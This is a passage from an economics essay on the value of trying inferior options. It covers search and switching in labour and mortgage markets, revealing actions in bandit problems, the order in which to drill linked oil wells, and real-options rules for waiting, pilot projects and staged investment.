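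The average vacancy attracted 59 applications. An employer filling one post has to reject nearly all of them, so a low ratio of hires to applications is not evidence that applicants were unwilling to move. Applicants also responded to pay. Among vacancies with the same job title, a 10% higher wage was associated with 7.4% more applications per view. Without the control for job title, better-paid vacancies attracted fewer applicants, because senior and specialized posts pay more and suit fewer people. In the published version, Marinescu and Wolthoff (2020) likewise interpret this negative relationship as a sign of large differences among applicants within an occupation.

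For mortgages, He cites Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues (2024) as showing a great deal of search and very little switching. *Searching for Approval*, their paper, is mainly about lenders turning borrowers down. A rejected applicant has to try another lender, so some people search a lot because they keep failing to get a loan. Using credit inquiries to measure search, Agarwal and colleagues found that frequent searchers in the United States paid higher interest rates than people who searched little. Frequent searchers were also less likely to be approved and more likely to default. But among borrowers with an average rejection rate below 1.25%, those who searched more paid lower rates. In a national survey, 28% of borrowers who had applied to several lenders said they did so because they were worried about qualifying.

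The mechanism is close to Weitzman's account of long shots. A borrower with search cost c and approval probability p benefits from finding a better rate only with probability p, and so behaves like someone who is sure of approval but has a search cost of c/p. The same ratio determines a long shot's reservation price. If lenders reject a quarter of applications, a researcher who looks only at the prices people accept will overestimate search costs by a third. This explanation does not require borrowers to be unsure of what they already have.

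According to Stanford University, the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and co-authors used a 2017 survey of American adults and found that about 39% of heterosexual couples had met online, compared with 22% in 2009. These figures cover only relationships that formed, so they don't measure how often contacts failed. They also don't show whether people used dating sites to assess an existing partner.

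He's interpretation also conflicts with the model. He argues that lower search costs led to much more browsing without a proportional rise in new relationships. In the model, though, the chance that someone who explores will switch does not depend on the search cost, so if lower costs double the number of people who explore, the number who switch should double too.

### Rival offers as leverage

The Canadian mortgage market resembles He's pattern. Allen, Clark and Houde (2019), in *Search Frictions and Market Power in Negotiated-Price Markets*, report that about 60% of borrowers said they had sought extra quotes, yet fewer than 30% borrowed from a lender other than their main bank. More than half of those who searched must therefore have stayed with their main bank.

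But a quote from a rival can be useful to someone who never intends to leave. Canadian banks advertise a common rate, and branch staff negotiate discounts. In the model that Allen and colleagues fitted to about 26,000 loans, the home bank makes the first offer. A customer who refuses it pays a search cost, and the lenders then bid against one another. On average, the markup was 90% higher for customers who did not search than for those who did. Customers still tended to stay, because the home bank had an advantage worth about $17 a month on a loan of $100,000. The average search cost was $1,150, which is high if reassurance is the only benefit. The data did not include refused offers or show who had searched, so these estimates depend on the bargaining model, and Allen and colleagues did not compare it with a catalytic one.

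Employees can use outside offers in the same way. Postel-Vinay and Robin (2002), in *Equilibrium Wage Dispersion with Worker and Employer Heterogeneity*, built and estimated a model of the labour market in which firms can respond to their employees' outside offers. Suppose an employee earns 30 but is worth 45 to the employer, and an interview elsewhere has an even chance of producing an offer of 36. The mean result is only 18, so the other job is unpromising. But if the offer comes, the employer will match it to keep someone worth 45. The interview is therefore worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, although the employee never leaves. The employee may already know exactly what both jobs are worth, in which case the catalytic value is zero.

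Postel-Vinay and Robin estimate that market imperfections account for around half of wage dispersion. This suggests that the terms people can get depend heavily on the alternatives they happen to find, although the estimate is not a direct count of matched offers.

Bargaining cannot explain every test of a poor alternative. An offer certain to be worth only 20 gives the employee no leverage, because the employer knows that nobody would accept it, but the employee might still use it as a benchmark. People who search and then stay should also get better pay or a better interest rate if they were bargaining, but keep the same terms if they were only comparing.

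Satisfaction is a less useful measure. He predicts that exploring and then staying makes people value the status quo more. With a gap of 5 and a σ of 10, those who stay raise their estimate by 5.1 on average, but those who leave lower theirs by 11.4, and the overall average doesn't change. People who stay are happier in this model because those with bad news have left. People who stay after a successful negotiation would also be happier.

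### Does comparison improve judgement?

Psychologists have found good evidence for He's premise that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, studied cases in which people prefer one option when they judge two side by side and the other when they judge each alone. In a later example (Hsee, 1998), people who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware judged it more favourably than others judged a larger set, which they also saw alone and which had the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger. Without a comparison, people relied on what was easy to judge, such as whether anything was broken. A review by Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman found such reversals in many studies.

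These results show that comparison changes judgements, but not that people pay to try inferior options for the sake of comparison. Comparison can also mislead. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often choose between options side by side but then live with only one, so a difference that looked important in the shop may hardly matter at home. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that the experiments leave open whether either way of judging, side by side or one at a time, is reliable.

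A bias of this kind could cancel the benefit of a catalytic test. With a gap of 5 and a σ of 10, an accurate comparison is worth 1.98. If comparing the options makes the status quo look 5 worse than it is, the test is worth 1.49, because the tester sometimes leaves when it would be better to stay. If the bias is 10, the tester leaves 69% of the time and the test is worth only 0.06.

Research on pay shows that many people do misjudge their own position. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) compared what German workers expected to earn elsewhere with objective benchmarks. Workers whose pay would change by 10% if they moved expected a change of only 1%. Those in low-paying firms underestimated wages elsewhere. In their model, such pessimism keeps workers in badly paid jobs.

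These workers could gain a lot from a benchmark, but their mistake makes them less likely to look for one. The testers in He's model know how uncertain they are and make no error on average, whereas someone who wrongly believes that other firms pay about the same sees little reason to explore. A move that raises pay by 10% and costs the equivalent of 4% is worthwhile, but a worker who expects a 1% rise will stay. The main problem in this case is too little search. Workers may be able to correct the mistake without going to any interviews. When Jäger and colleagues told workers what similar people earned, the workers corrected their beliefs and changed their job search plans.

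He proposes using pay-transparency laws to test the theory. The argument is that if people search to assess their present job, telling them its relative worth should reduce search. That holds for someone who learns that the job is good, but someone who learns that it is no better than the alternatives has a new reason to look at them. Suppose the gap is 10, both standard deviations are 5, and a test costs 0.5, ignoring delay. Before disclosure, nobody explores, because exploring is worth only 0.25. After everyone learns the value of their status quo, about 13% find it close enough to the challenger's expected value to make a test worthwhile. Transparency can therefore increase search in He's model, so a useful study would have to separate workers who received good news about their jobs from those who received bad news.

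## Poor options that reveal the value of other options

Trying a poor option can also show which of several untried options is best. Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe an extreme case that they call a revealing action. In a version with ten ordinary actions, numbered 1 to 10, one gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give no reward. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good action. This reward is never more than 0.5, so the extra action is never the best choice for someone who knows θ. But anyone who uses it once can work out θ from the reward and use the good action from then on.

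In this version, the extra action has an expected payoff of 0.146 at the outset, compared with 0.1 for each ordinary action, so even someone who cared only about the present would start with it. To see when a revealing action justifies a loss, suppose instead that it has a payoff of −1 and shows which of the ten actions is good. The good action yields 1 per period forever.

A tester who reveals first pays 1 now and earns 1 in every later period, which is worth

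−1 + δ/(1 − δ).

A tester who tries the ten actions in turn is equally likely to find the good one on any of the ten tries. That plan is worth

(1 − δ¹⁰)/(10(1 − δ)²).

If we multiply both values by 1 − δ, we find that revealing first is better when 2δ − 1 exceeds the average of 1, δ, δ², …, δ⁹. This happens when δ is above about 0.64.

| δ | Value of revealing first | Value of trying in turn | Highest cost at which revealing pays |
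|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 1.33 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 8.00 | 6.51 | 2.49 |
| 0.99 | 98.00 | 95.62 | 3.38 |

A very patient tester can compare the two approaches by counting periods. Trying the actions in turn wastes 4.5 periods on average, while the revealing action wastes one period and costs 1, so revealing saves 2.5. But if the revealing action costs more than 3.5, trying the actions in turn is better at any discount factor.

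Whether revealing first is better also depends on the number of ordinary actions. With a cost of 1, it is better with six or more if δ is 0.9, and with eight or more if δ is 0.7. If δ is 0.5 or less, it is never better, because the later payoffs don't cover the cost.

### Rules that miss revealing actions

Two popular rules for bandit problems never select a revealing action. A tester using Thompson sampling picks each action with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best, and the revealing action has no chance of being the best. A tester using an upper-confidence rule picks the action with the highest payoff that is still plausible. Any untried ordinary action might yield 1, so this tester always picks one over the revealing action, which is certain to yield less. Both testers end up trying the ordinary actions one at a time.

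These rules work well when each action provides information only about itself, because there is then no reason to use an action that cannot be the best. The expected improvement, which sets the reservation price of a closed box, has the same limitation because it counts only the chance that the tested option will itself beat the fallback.

Passing over an informative action can lead to a large loss even when its expected payoff is no lower. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one of d components is good, and the tester can divide a stake of 1 equally among any of them. The payoff is the share placed on the good component. With 64 components, staking everything on one and spreading the stake over 32 both have an expected payoff of 1/64. But spreading it over 32 rules out half the components whatever the result, so a tester who keeps halving finds the good one in six rounds. Thompson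 sampling and upper-confidence rules choose only actions that could be the best one, so they stake everything on one component at a time and may need about ten times as many rounds.

### Weighing loss against information

Russo and Van Roy propose a rule that takes such information into account, which they call information-directed sampling. In each period the tester chooses the probabilities π of using each action so as to minimize

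Δ(π)²/g(π).

Here Δ(π) is the expected loss in that period compared with using the best action, and g(π) is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which action is best. The ratio Δ(π)²/g(π) is the squared expected loss per bit of information.

In the example with a cost of 1, an ordinary action has an expected loss of 0.9 and provides 0.47 bits, for a ratio of 1.73. The revealing action has a loss of 2, because it costs 1 while the best action would have paid 1. It provides 3.32 bits, for a ratio of 1.20. Mixing the two is better still, with the lowest ratio, 1.11, reached when the tester uses the revealing action with 49% probability and otherwise tries an ordinary one.

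That answer is the same at every discount factor because the formula doesn't contain one. A tester with δ at 0.9 should always start with the revealing action, and one with δ at 0.5 should never use it, but under the rule both would use it about half the time. For now, the rule suits people who will choose many times and hardly discount the future. Russo and Van Roy acknowledge that methods of this kind are not designed for problems where time preference is important, though they believe theirs could be extended.

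Information-directed sampling outperformed both Thompson sampling and upper-confidence rules in simulations of three standard bandit problems: one with success-or-failure payoffs, one with normally distributed payoffs, and one with payoffs that depend linearly on an action's features. Russo and Van Roy found the success-or-failure result especially surprising, because versions of the other rules are optimal for that problem in the long run. But the ratio can be hard to calculate when there are many actions.

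The rule counts only information about which action is best. A shop that can display all its products at once does not need to know which one a customer likes second best, because displaying everything is the best choice anyway. If the shop valued all information about the customer, it would keep withdrawing products to learn the full ranking, and would lose sales.

Another approach, the knowledge gradient, measures a test's value by how much it is expected to improve the very next decision. This counts information about other options, but it can fail when changing the choice takes several results. Suppose one option succeeds 50% of the time, and a doubtful one has a 20% chance of having a 75% success rate and otherwise has a 25% success rate. One success raises the doubtful option's estimated success rate from 35% to 46%, which is still below 50%, and a second would raise it to 60%. A tester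 following the knowledge gradient never tries the doubtful option, however long the horizon, because no single result would change the choice. Judging weak tests one at a time prevents a company from starting any for the same reason.

### Why one number per option is not enough

An action that reveals the best of ten others and an action that reveals nothing can both have a payoff of −1. The Gittins index depends only on an action's own payoffs, so it is −1 for both, and the rule ranks both last. A patient tester should start with the informative action and never use the other.

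The bonus He adds to the index is the information an arm provides about the status quo, multiplied by a price, β. In the proof, He treats this information as an extra payoff, puts it into the formula for the Gittins index, and asserts, without deriving this, that the resulting rule is optimal.

Information about one option is hard to value because its value depends on all the other options. In the earlier example of a supplier equally likely to be worth 50 or 10, learning the supplier's actual value is worth 5 if the company could switch to a rival worth 20, 7.5 if it could switch to one worth 25, and nothing if every alternative is worth less than 10. The tester therefore has to solve the whole problem to value the information, and an index is useful only because it makes that unnecessary.

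The bonuses also depend on one another. If two arms would each reveal the status quo's value, using either removes the bonus from both. He's modified index may still be a reasonable rule of thumb for someone who can estimate β.

### Drilling a loss-making well first

Oil exploration is a more realistic case, because neighbouring sites often share geological features. In *Optimal Sequential Exploration*, Bickel and Smith (2006) simplify a problem from a consulting project in which a company was considering six deep-water wells. They assume that each well takes about six weeks to drill and use a discount factor of 0.99 for that period. The company's experts estimated each well's chance of success and how a success at one would change the chances at another.

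All six wells lose money on average. The table gives their values in millions of dollars. Their values after a success at well 3 follow from the experts' estimates.

| Well | Chance of success | Expected value alone | Expected value alone after a success at well 3 | Value of the best programme starting with this well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −1.75 | 4.5 | 10.88 |
| 2 | 49% | −2.85 | 1.0 | 14.34 |
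| 3 | 53% | −0.55 | – | 14.40 |
| 4 | 83% | −2.65 | −2.65 | 11.61 |
| 5 | 33% | −0.20 | 5.2 | 11.44 |
| 6 | 18% | −2.00 | 11.0 | 10.64 |

A company that has to decide in advance which of the six wells to drill should drill none. If it can decide after each result, it should start with well 3. If well 3 is dry, the company should give up the whole area. If well 3 succeeds, four of the other five wells become profitable on their own, and the company should drill well 6 next. The whole programme is worth $14.4 million.

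So the company should drill well 3 first, even though it expects to lose money on that well. Well 5 has a smaller expected loss, but starting there is worth about $3 million less. Well 4 is the most likely to succeed, but the company should never drill it, because its result is independent of the others and so provides no information about them.

A good first test has a fair chance of producing a result that changes what the company does next. The value of well 3 as such a test is easiest to see with only two wells. Suppose the company drills well 3 and then drills well 6 only if well 3 succeeds. This plan is worth −0.55 + 0.99 × 0.53 × 11.0 = 5.2. If the company starts with well 6 instead, a success makes well 3 worth 24.3, but well 6 succeeds only 18% of the time, so the plan is worth 2.3.

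Patience hardly affects the decision in this example. The two-well plan, starting with well 3, is worth −0.55 + 5.83δ. Because the loss on the first well is small, this is positive whenever δ is above 0.09. Drilling costs matter more. The plan remains worthwhile if each well costs up to $3.4 million more at δ = 0.99, or up to $3.2 million more at δ = 0.9. In the full programme, the expected loss on well 3 could reach almost $15 million before starting there stopped being worthwhile.

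No index can solve this problem, as a small change in the figures shows. If a success at well 5 were worth $41 million instead of $40 million, the company should start with well 2 rather than well 3. Nothing about wells 2 and 3 has changed, so an index that scores each well on its own would still rank them in the same order. The best order changes because a success at well 2 makes well 5 much more likely to succeed, so well 2 becomes a more useful test when a success at well 5 is worth more.

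With the exponential utility function from the discussion of catalytic exploration, the company should drill nothing if its risk aversion, γ, is above 1/92 per million dollars. Even a slightly risk-averse company should start with well 2, because wells 2 and 5 cost less when they fail than wells 3 and 6.

The experts' estimates of how the wells are linked therefore matter as much as their estimates for each well. Bickel and Smith simulated 5,000 sets of probabilities in which successes tended to occur together, keeping the same payoffs. A company that ignored the links would have lost $15.3 million on average, or 18% of what the best plan was worth.

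### When a profitable test is available

Brown and Smith (2013) reached a different answer about where to start in a later, larger study, also called *Optimal Sequential Exploration*, of 25 possible drilling targets in the Norwegian North Sea. The problem has about 10¹⁵ possible states, too many to solve exactly, so they divided the targets into groups, used those groups to find good plans, and calculated how much better any other plan could be.

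One target, 9A, loses money on average, but it is fairly cheap to drill and the result reveals a great deal about its neighbours. Considering 9A's group alone, Brown and Smith found that the company should drill 9A first if it would get less than $9.5 billion by giving up the group. If it would get between $43 billion and $66 billion, it should start with 5C, which has the highest expected value in the group but is less informative. With an alternative that good, the company would leave many of the weaker targets undrilled, so information about them is worth less.

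For the whole field, however, their best plans start with 10B, the target with the highest expected value. They could not prove that 10B is the best target to start with, but they ruled out starting with 9A. Their best plan comes within 0.4% of the optimum if the company knows that gas formed in the area, and within 1% if it doesn't know.

The results also separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of choosing wells in order to learn.

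| Way of choosing wells | Value if the company knows gas formed | Value if it is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks targets once by expected value | $20.2 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Updates the ranking after each well | $22.7 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Also plans ahead within large groups | $23.2 billion | $17.7 billion |

Most of the gain comes from updating the ranking after each well. Planning ahead adds only 2% in one case and 5% in the other. When the best-looking options are also informative, a company can learn a lot without giving anything up.

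Planning only one step ahead can earn less than not planning ahead. Brown and Smith tested a rule that looks one well ahead and assumes that the company will learn nothing after that, so it overvalues early information. With gas known to have formed, the rule starts with 9B, an informative but unattractive target, and earns $22.2 billion, less than the company would earn by only updating the ranking. In Bickel and Smith's example, no well was profitable to start with, so the company had to accept a loss to learn anything.

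### Searching among similar items

Sometimes options are linked because similar ones have similar values. Kellogg Insight's *The Goldilocks Approach to Searching for Something New* mentions a pharmaceutical company looking for the right dose of a new drug. A dose close to one that worked well will probably also work well, while a very different dose could be much better or much worse.

Wong (2025), in *Forward-looking experimentation of correlated alternatives*, models a tester who moves along a line of options, such as a firm trying out larger and larger sizes. Each option's value equals its neighbour's plus a small random change, up or down. The tester earns the value of the option it is using and pays a learning cost that rises with how fast it moves to new options. It can return to the best option found so far at any time.

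Suppose values have no trend. Once the tester has moved past the best option found so far, every new option has a lower expected value than the best one, so it is unpromising in the sense used here. The tester should still continue for a while, because values may rise again further along and the tester can always return to the best one. Wong shows that the best plan is to stop once the current option is worse than the best one by a fixed amount. This amount is larger when the tester is more patient, search costs are lower, values tend to rise along the line, or values vary more.

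Wong's equations give simple proportions if there is no trend and the learning cost is ks²/2, where s is the speed of exploration and k sets the level of the cost. The tolerated fall is then proportional to

σ^(4/3)/(r^(2/3)k^(1/3)),

where r is the discount rate and σ measures how much values vary along the line. Halving the discount rate therefore raises the tolerated fall by 59%, while halving the cost raises it by only 26%. With σ and k equal to 1, the tester gives up after a fall of 4.2 at a discount rate of 5%, and after a fall of 2.6 at 10%.

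In the model, the tester should also explore faster as results get worse, until it stops. In this example, it moves 38% faster just before giving up than when it has just found a new best option. The worse the current option, the more the tester loses by lingering, and Wong proves that this outweighs the falling value of exploration.

Wong's tester can reach new options only by moving gradually along the line. Malladi (2025), in *Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look*, studies a searcher who chooses where to look next, knows only that similar items have similar qualities, and wants the best guaranteed result. Suppose a drug's quality can change by at most 1 per milligram of dose, and a 10 mg dose has a quality of 5. A 12 mg dose must have a quality between 3 and 7, and a 14 mg dose between 1 and 9. Looking further away raises the highest possible quality but lowers the guaranteed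 minimum. Malladi finds that a searcher who plans ahead typically looks closer to past discoveries than one who considers only the next look.

### What a failure says about the next attempt

When options are linked, one option's failure can make the others look better or worse. In the example with ten actions, the tester knows that one is good, so a failure on the first try raises each remaining action's chance of being good from 10% to 11%. A dry well, by contrast, suggests that nearby wells will be dry too.

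This difference helps explain why repeating a discovery is easier than making one. Someone who knows that others have succeeded can treat a failure as a reason to try something sufficiently different, while the first person to make the attempt has to consider that no approach may work.

Suppose each attempt costs 5 and success is worth 100. If the goal is achievable, each new approach has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. A researcher who knows the goal is achievable should continue until an approach works, because each attempt has an expected return of 20, which exceeds its cost. A researcher who starts out thinking there is only a 50% chance that the goal is achievable should give up after five failures, when that chance has fallen to just under 25% and the expected return from another attempt is slightly less than its cost.

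If each attempt cost 2.5 instead, the doubtful researcher should make up to nine attempts. If each attempt cost 5, but each result took a period to arrive and δ were 0.7, the limit would be three. The researcher who knows that the goal is achievable should continue in both cases, since the delayed return of 14 is still well above the cost. Learning that someone else has succeeded can therefore justify many more attempts, even if it provides no information about which approach to try.

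## Waiting, staged projects and first steps that open new options

A valuable real option can be a reason to start early or to wait, depending on how the missing information can be obtained. A researcher has a reason to start early because the only way to learn whether a method works is to try it. A builder who wants to know next year's price of steel has a reason to hold back, because waiting is enough to find out.

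Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives a small example of each. In one, a firm can pay 1 for the opening phase of a project that will be worth 2.8 when finished. This phase has an even chance of completing the project; otherwise, the firm must pay another 4 to finish it. The expected total cost is 3, so a firm that had to commit to finishing would lose 0.2 on average. A firm that can walk away should pay for the opening phase and give up if the project needs more work, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 2.8 − 1 = 0.4.

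In the other example, a project costs 3 and is worth 3.2, so building now would make a profit of 0.2. Next period the cost will change to 2 or 4, with equal probability, whatever the firm does. A firm that waits, and builds only if the cost falls, makes an expected profit of 0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = 0.6.

Pindyck leaves out discounting here, but patience strengthens both conclusions. If the first phase takes one period, starting it is worthwhile when δ is above 0.71. Waiting for a lower cost is better than building today when δ is above one third. A patient firm is therefore more willing to experiment and to wait before committing.

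### When to make an irreversible investment

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, used a model to calculate how far a project's benefits should exceed its costs before a firm invests. They begin with the example of a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. Because the canal would damage the wetland permanently, waiting has option value, so the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

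In the model, a firm can invest at any time for a fixed cost, F. The project's present value, V, moves up and down at random, with a trend growth rate of α and a volatility of σ a year. The firm picks a trigger value, C, and invests when V first reaches it, which gains it C − F. At a discount rate of r, one unit received at that moment is worth (V/C)^ε today, where ε is the positive solution of

½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r.

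The right to invest is therefore worth

(C − F)(V/C)^ε.

A higher trigger brings a larger gain but a longer wait. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives the best trigger:

C* = Fε/(ε − 1).

This rule became the standard model of real options, partly through a 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. The table applies the rule to a project whose value has no trend and a volatility of 20%, the figure McDonald and Siegel give for the stock market. The last column assumes that the project's present value equals its current yearly income divided by the discount rate.

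| Discount rate | Value at which to invest, as a multiple of cost | Worth of the right to invest when V equals F | Yearly income at which to invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.62 | 34% of cost | 5.2% of cost |
| 4% | 2.00 | 25% of cost | 8.0% of cost |
| 8% | 1.64 | 18% of cost | 13.1% of cost |

At a discount rate of 4%, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Many firms that follow this rule will never invest. If the project's value starts equal to its cost and has no trend, the chance that it ever rises enough to trigger investment is the cost divided by the value that triggers investment. That chance is 50% at a discount rate of 4% and 38% at 2%.

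If a project's present value is held fixed, patience makes an irreversible commitment harder to justify and a trial easier to justify. But patience also raises the present value, so the most patient firm can be the first to invest even though it requires the highest ratio of value to cost. Suppose a project yields 6% of its cost each year. At a discount rate of 2%, it is worth three times its cost, so the firm should invest. At 4%, it is worth 1.5 times its cost, so the firm should wait. At 8%, it is worth less than it costs.

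The effect of the discount rate also depends on what is held fixed. McDonald and Siegel fix the project's growth rate, while writers on share options usually fix the dividend rate, so that a higher interest rate goes with faster growth in the share price. If the project above paid out 4% a year at both discount rates, raising the rate from 4% to 8% would raise the required multiple from 2.00 to 2.78.

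Waiting is less attractive when the opportunity is fading. If V tends to fall by 5% a year, for example because competitors are gradually entering the market, the required multiple at a discount rate of 2% drops from 2.62 to 1.36. If V tends to fall by 25% a year, it drops to 1.08. The risk of a sudden loss also lowers the multiple. A 6% yearly chance that a rival's invention makes the project worthless has the same effect as adding 6 percentage points to the discount rate, which lowers the multiple from 2.62 to 1.64.

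For waiting to help the firm, V must also be able to change. With no trend in V, only the ratio of the discount rate to σ² matters, so halving the volatility has the same effect as quadrupling the discount rate. If V never changed, the firm should invest immediately if V exceeded F. The same is true if the firm could always undo the investment at no cost, which is why the company in the supplier example had no reason to delay a trial order that left it free to go back.

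### Paying for a pilot

Now suppose that a firm can learn only by acting. It can build a pilot plant for 3 and learn a period later whether a full-sized plant would work. There is a 15% chance that it would. The full-sized plant costs another 40 and is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't.

Committing to both stages would cost 43, for an expected benefit of 15. Building only the pilot, and completing the project only if the pilot succeeds, is worth

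0.15 × (100 − 40)δ − 3 = 9δ − 3.

The pilot is therefore worth building if δ is above one third. The calculation is the same as for the rival supplier, with the completion cost of 40 in place of the incumbent's value. The lowest chance of success that justifies the pilot is 3/(60δ), which is 5.6% at δ = 0.9 and 7.1% at δ = 0.7.

These figures assume that the full-sized plant pays off as soon as the firm builds it. If construction takes another period, δ must be above 0.69 instead of one third, because the firm pays the 40 a period before it receives the 100. With the original timing and δ = 0.9, the pilot must also be right at least 87% of the time, or the firm will build too many plants that don't work.

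A firm that follows this plan abandons 85% of its pilots. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin point out in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* that the money spent on abandoned pilots isn't wasted, because the chance to stop early is what makes the project worth starting.

They illustrate this with a two-stage project whose benefit depends on two independent chance outcomes, one revealed by each stage. Suppose the first stage costs 5 and shows whether the expected benefit is 40 or −20, with even odds. The second stage costs 20, and the firm must complete it to collect anything. Before the first stage, the expected benefit is 10 and the total cost is 25, so committing to both stages loses 15 on average. If the firm instead stops after bad news, the project is worth 0.5 × (40 − 20) − 5 = 5.

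If the second stage could move the benefit up or down by 15, the project would still be worth 5, because the firm would learn the outcome only after paying for everything. Uncertainty makes a staged project more attractive only if the firm can resolve it before most of the spending. A firm that can choose the order of the stages should therefore start with those that resolve the most uncertainty per unit of cost.

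### A rule for projects with many stages

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, found a simple rule for a project that the firm can review continuously. The firm expects to spend C to finish, and collects the benefit only at the end. Its current estimate of the benefit has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. As work proceeds, μ moves up or down with the results, and σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The firm should continue if

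C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The right-hand side is the average of those values of Y that are at least μ. It rises with both μ and σ, so a project with a poor expected benefit can still pass if the benefit is uncertain enough.

The table gives the lowest expected benefit at which a firm should continue when finishing the project would cost 40.

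| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 |
| 20 | 31.4 |
| 40 | 12.1 |
| 80 | −41.4 |

A firm that had to commit in advance would need an expected benefit of 40 in every row. With continuous review, the required benefit falls below zero once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost. The firm would then start a project even if it expected the finished project to have a negative benefit, because it will finish only if the estimate improves.

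The value of the project at any point is

μ − C + σL(μ/σ)/Pr(Y ≥ μ̄),

where μ̄ is the lowest acceptable expected benefit and L is the function that gave catalytic value earlier. With a remaining cost of 40 and a standard deviation of 80, a project with an expected benefit of zero is worth 5.7. Committing to finish it would lose 40.

The rule's simple form depends on uncertainty and remaining cost shrinking together, but Roberts and Weitzman also consider cases where they don't. Wind-tunnel tests on small models, for example, can remove much of the uncertainty about a new aircraft while using little of the budget. When uncertainty falls faster than remaining cost, the firm should be very lenient at the start and become stricter as the project nears completion. If every unit of spending resolves the same amount of variance, the firm should start strict and become more lenient, so a long project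 has to look almost good enough for full commitment before the firm begins.

### Should a government fund an unprofitable fuel?

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied the rule to the US government's decision in 1980 on whether to subsidize liquid fuel made from coal. They assumed that $10 billion in subsidies would pay for three to five full-sized plants and remove uncertainty with a standard deviation of $10 a barrel. If the fuel proved cheap enough, an industry producing a million barrels a day would follow after ten years. They used a discount rate of 5%.

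Their formula gives very different answers depending on how often the government can reconsider.

| Government's freedom to stop | Highest expected cost of coal fuel, relative to oil, at which to begin |
|---|---|
| None | $2.54 a barrel cheaper |
| One review, after spending the whole subsidy | $3.35 a barrel dearer |
| Continuous review | $11 a barrel dearer |

Weitzman and colleagues expected that three or four chances to stop would be almost as good as continuous review. A programme that reports only at the end loses most of the benefit, because by then the government has spent the entire $10 billion.

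Patience matters a great deal here because the subsidy comes first and the industry's profits start ten years later. With continuous review, a government with a 2% discount rate should begin even if it expects coal fuel to cost about $18 a barrel more than oil. At 10%, it should begin only if it expects coal fuel to be at least 60 cents cheaper. This is the reverse of McDonald and Siegel's result, because here the government learns nothing by waiting.

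Weitzman and colleagues estimated that coal fuel would cost $44 a barrel, while oil cost $30. That $14 premium was too high if it was going to last. But if oil rose 3.2% a year, and half the cost of coal fuel rose with it while the other half stayed constant, the premium would fall to $11 within ten years. They concluded that the programme was worth starting under plausible assumptions about oil prices, and that the government should drop it if the estimates did not improve. The standard deviation of $10 was an informed guess, based partly on conversations with energy specialists, and it affected the answer more than the size of the subsidy did.

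### Costs that only building reveals

In Roberts and Weitzman's model, uncertainty about future costs makes no difference, because the firm learns nothing about the cost of later stages by doing the work. Pindyck studied the opposite case, in which the firm knows the value of the finished project but not its cost. He divided uncertainty about cost into two kinds. Technical uncertainty is about how much work the project will need, which the firm can find out only by building. Input cost uncertainty is about wages, prices and regulations, which change regardless of whether the firm builds.

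With no discounting and only technical uncertainty, a firm should start if the expected cost is below

K* = (1 + β²/2)V,

where V is the value of the finished project and β measures technical uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the total cost is half of its expected value, β is 0.63 and the firm should start even if it expects the project to cost 1.2 times what it will be worth. If the standard deviation equals the expected cost, β is 1 and the limit rises to 1.5 times the project's worth.

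A perfectly patient firm, which does not discount the future, should never start building if there is any input cost uncertainty, because it would always do better to wait until the cost had fallen close to zero. So it is most willing to build when building is the only way to learn the cost, and least willing when the cost changes by itself.

The next table gives some of Pindyck's results with discounting. The finished project is worth 10, the discount rate is 5% and the firm can spend at most 2 a year. Each entry is the highest expected cost at which the firm should build.

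| Technical uncertainty (standard deviation of total cost) | Stable input costs | Input costs with 20% yearly volatility | Input costs with 40% yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.93 | 4.95 | 2.89 |
| 47% of expected cost | 10.69 | 5.90 | 3.43 |
| 100% of expected cost | 13.77 | 7.57 | 4.38 |

Input cost uncertainty has the stronger effect. Even when technical uncertainty is very high, 20% yearly volatility in input costs leaves the limit below that of a firm with no uncertainty. Pindyck concluded that cost uncertainty discourages most large industrial projects, and that research and development is the most likely exception. But he assumed that technical uncertainty is spread evenly over the project. If the early phases resolved most of it, firms would have a stronger reason to begin.

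Pindyck used the model to judge nuclear power stations in the United States at the end of 1982. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000, and utilities expected to pay $1,435 for it on average. With stable input costs, the highest expected cost at which building was worthwhile was between $1,550 and $1,881, depending on technical uncertainty. But costs were changing unpredictably, mostly because of new regulations. With a yearly volatility of 7%, the limit fell to $1,293 or less, and with 20% it fell to $887 or less. The average plant was therefore not worth starting yet, even though it was expected to cost less than it was worth.

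At the higher volatility, utilities would even have done better to suspend work on plants up to about 40% complete, assuming they could stop at no cost and resume later. Several utilities did cancel plants around this time, and Pindyck's results seem to justify some of those decisions. The volatility range is wide because it is based on only six years of data.

### Steps that lead to other options

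A pilot plant leads to one further decision, while other first steps open options that were not available before. Suppose a worker earns 5 a year in a secure job. A one-year apprenticeship would cost 2 and lead to a new job with a 30% chance of paying 12 a year and a 70% chance of paying 1. The new job pays 4.3 a year on average, so a worker who had to stay in it should never take the apprenticeship.

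A worker who can return to the secure job should calculate a Gittins index for the apprenticeship that includes the good job it may lead to. The best stopping rule is to leave if the new job pays 1. The index is then

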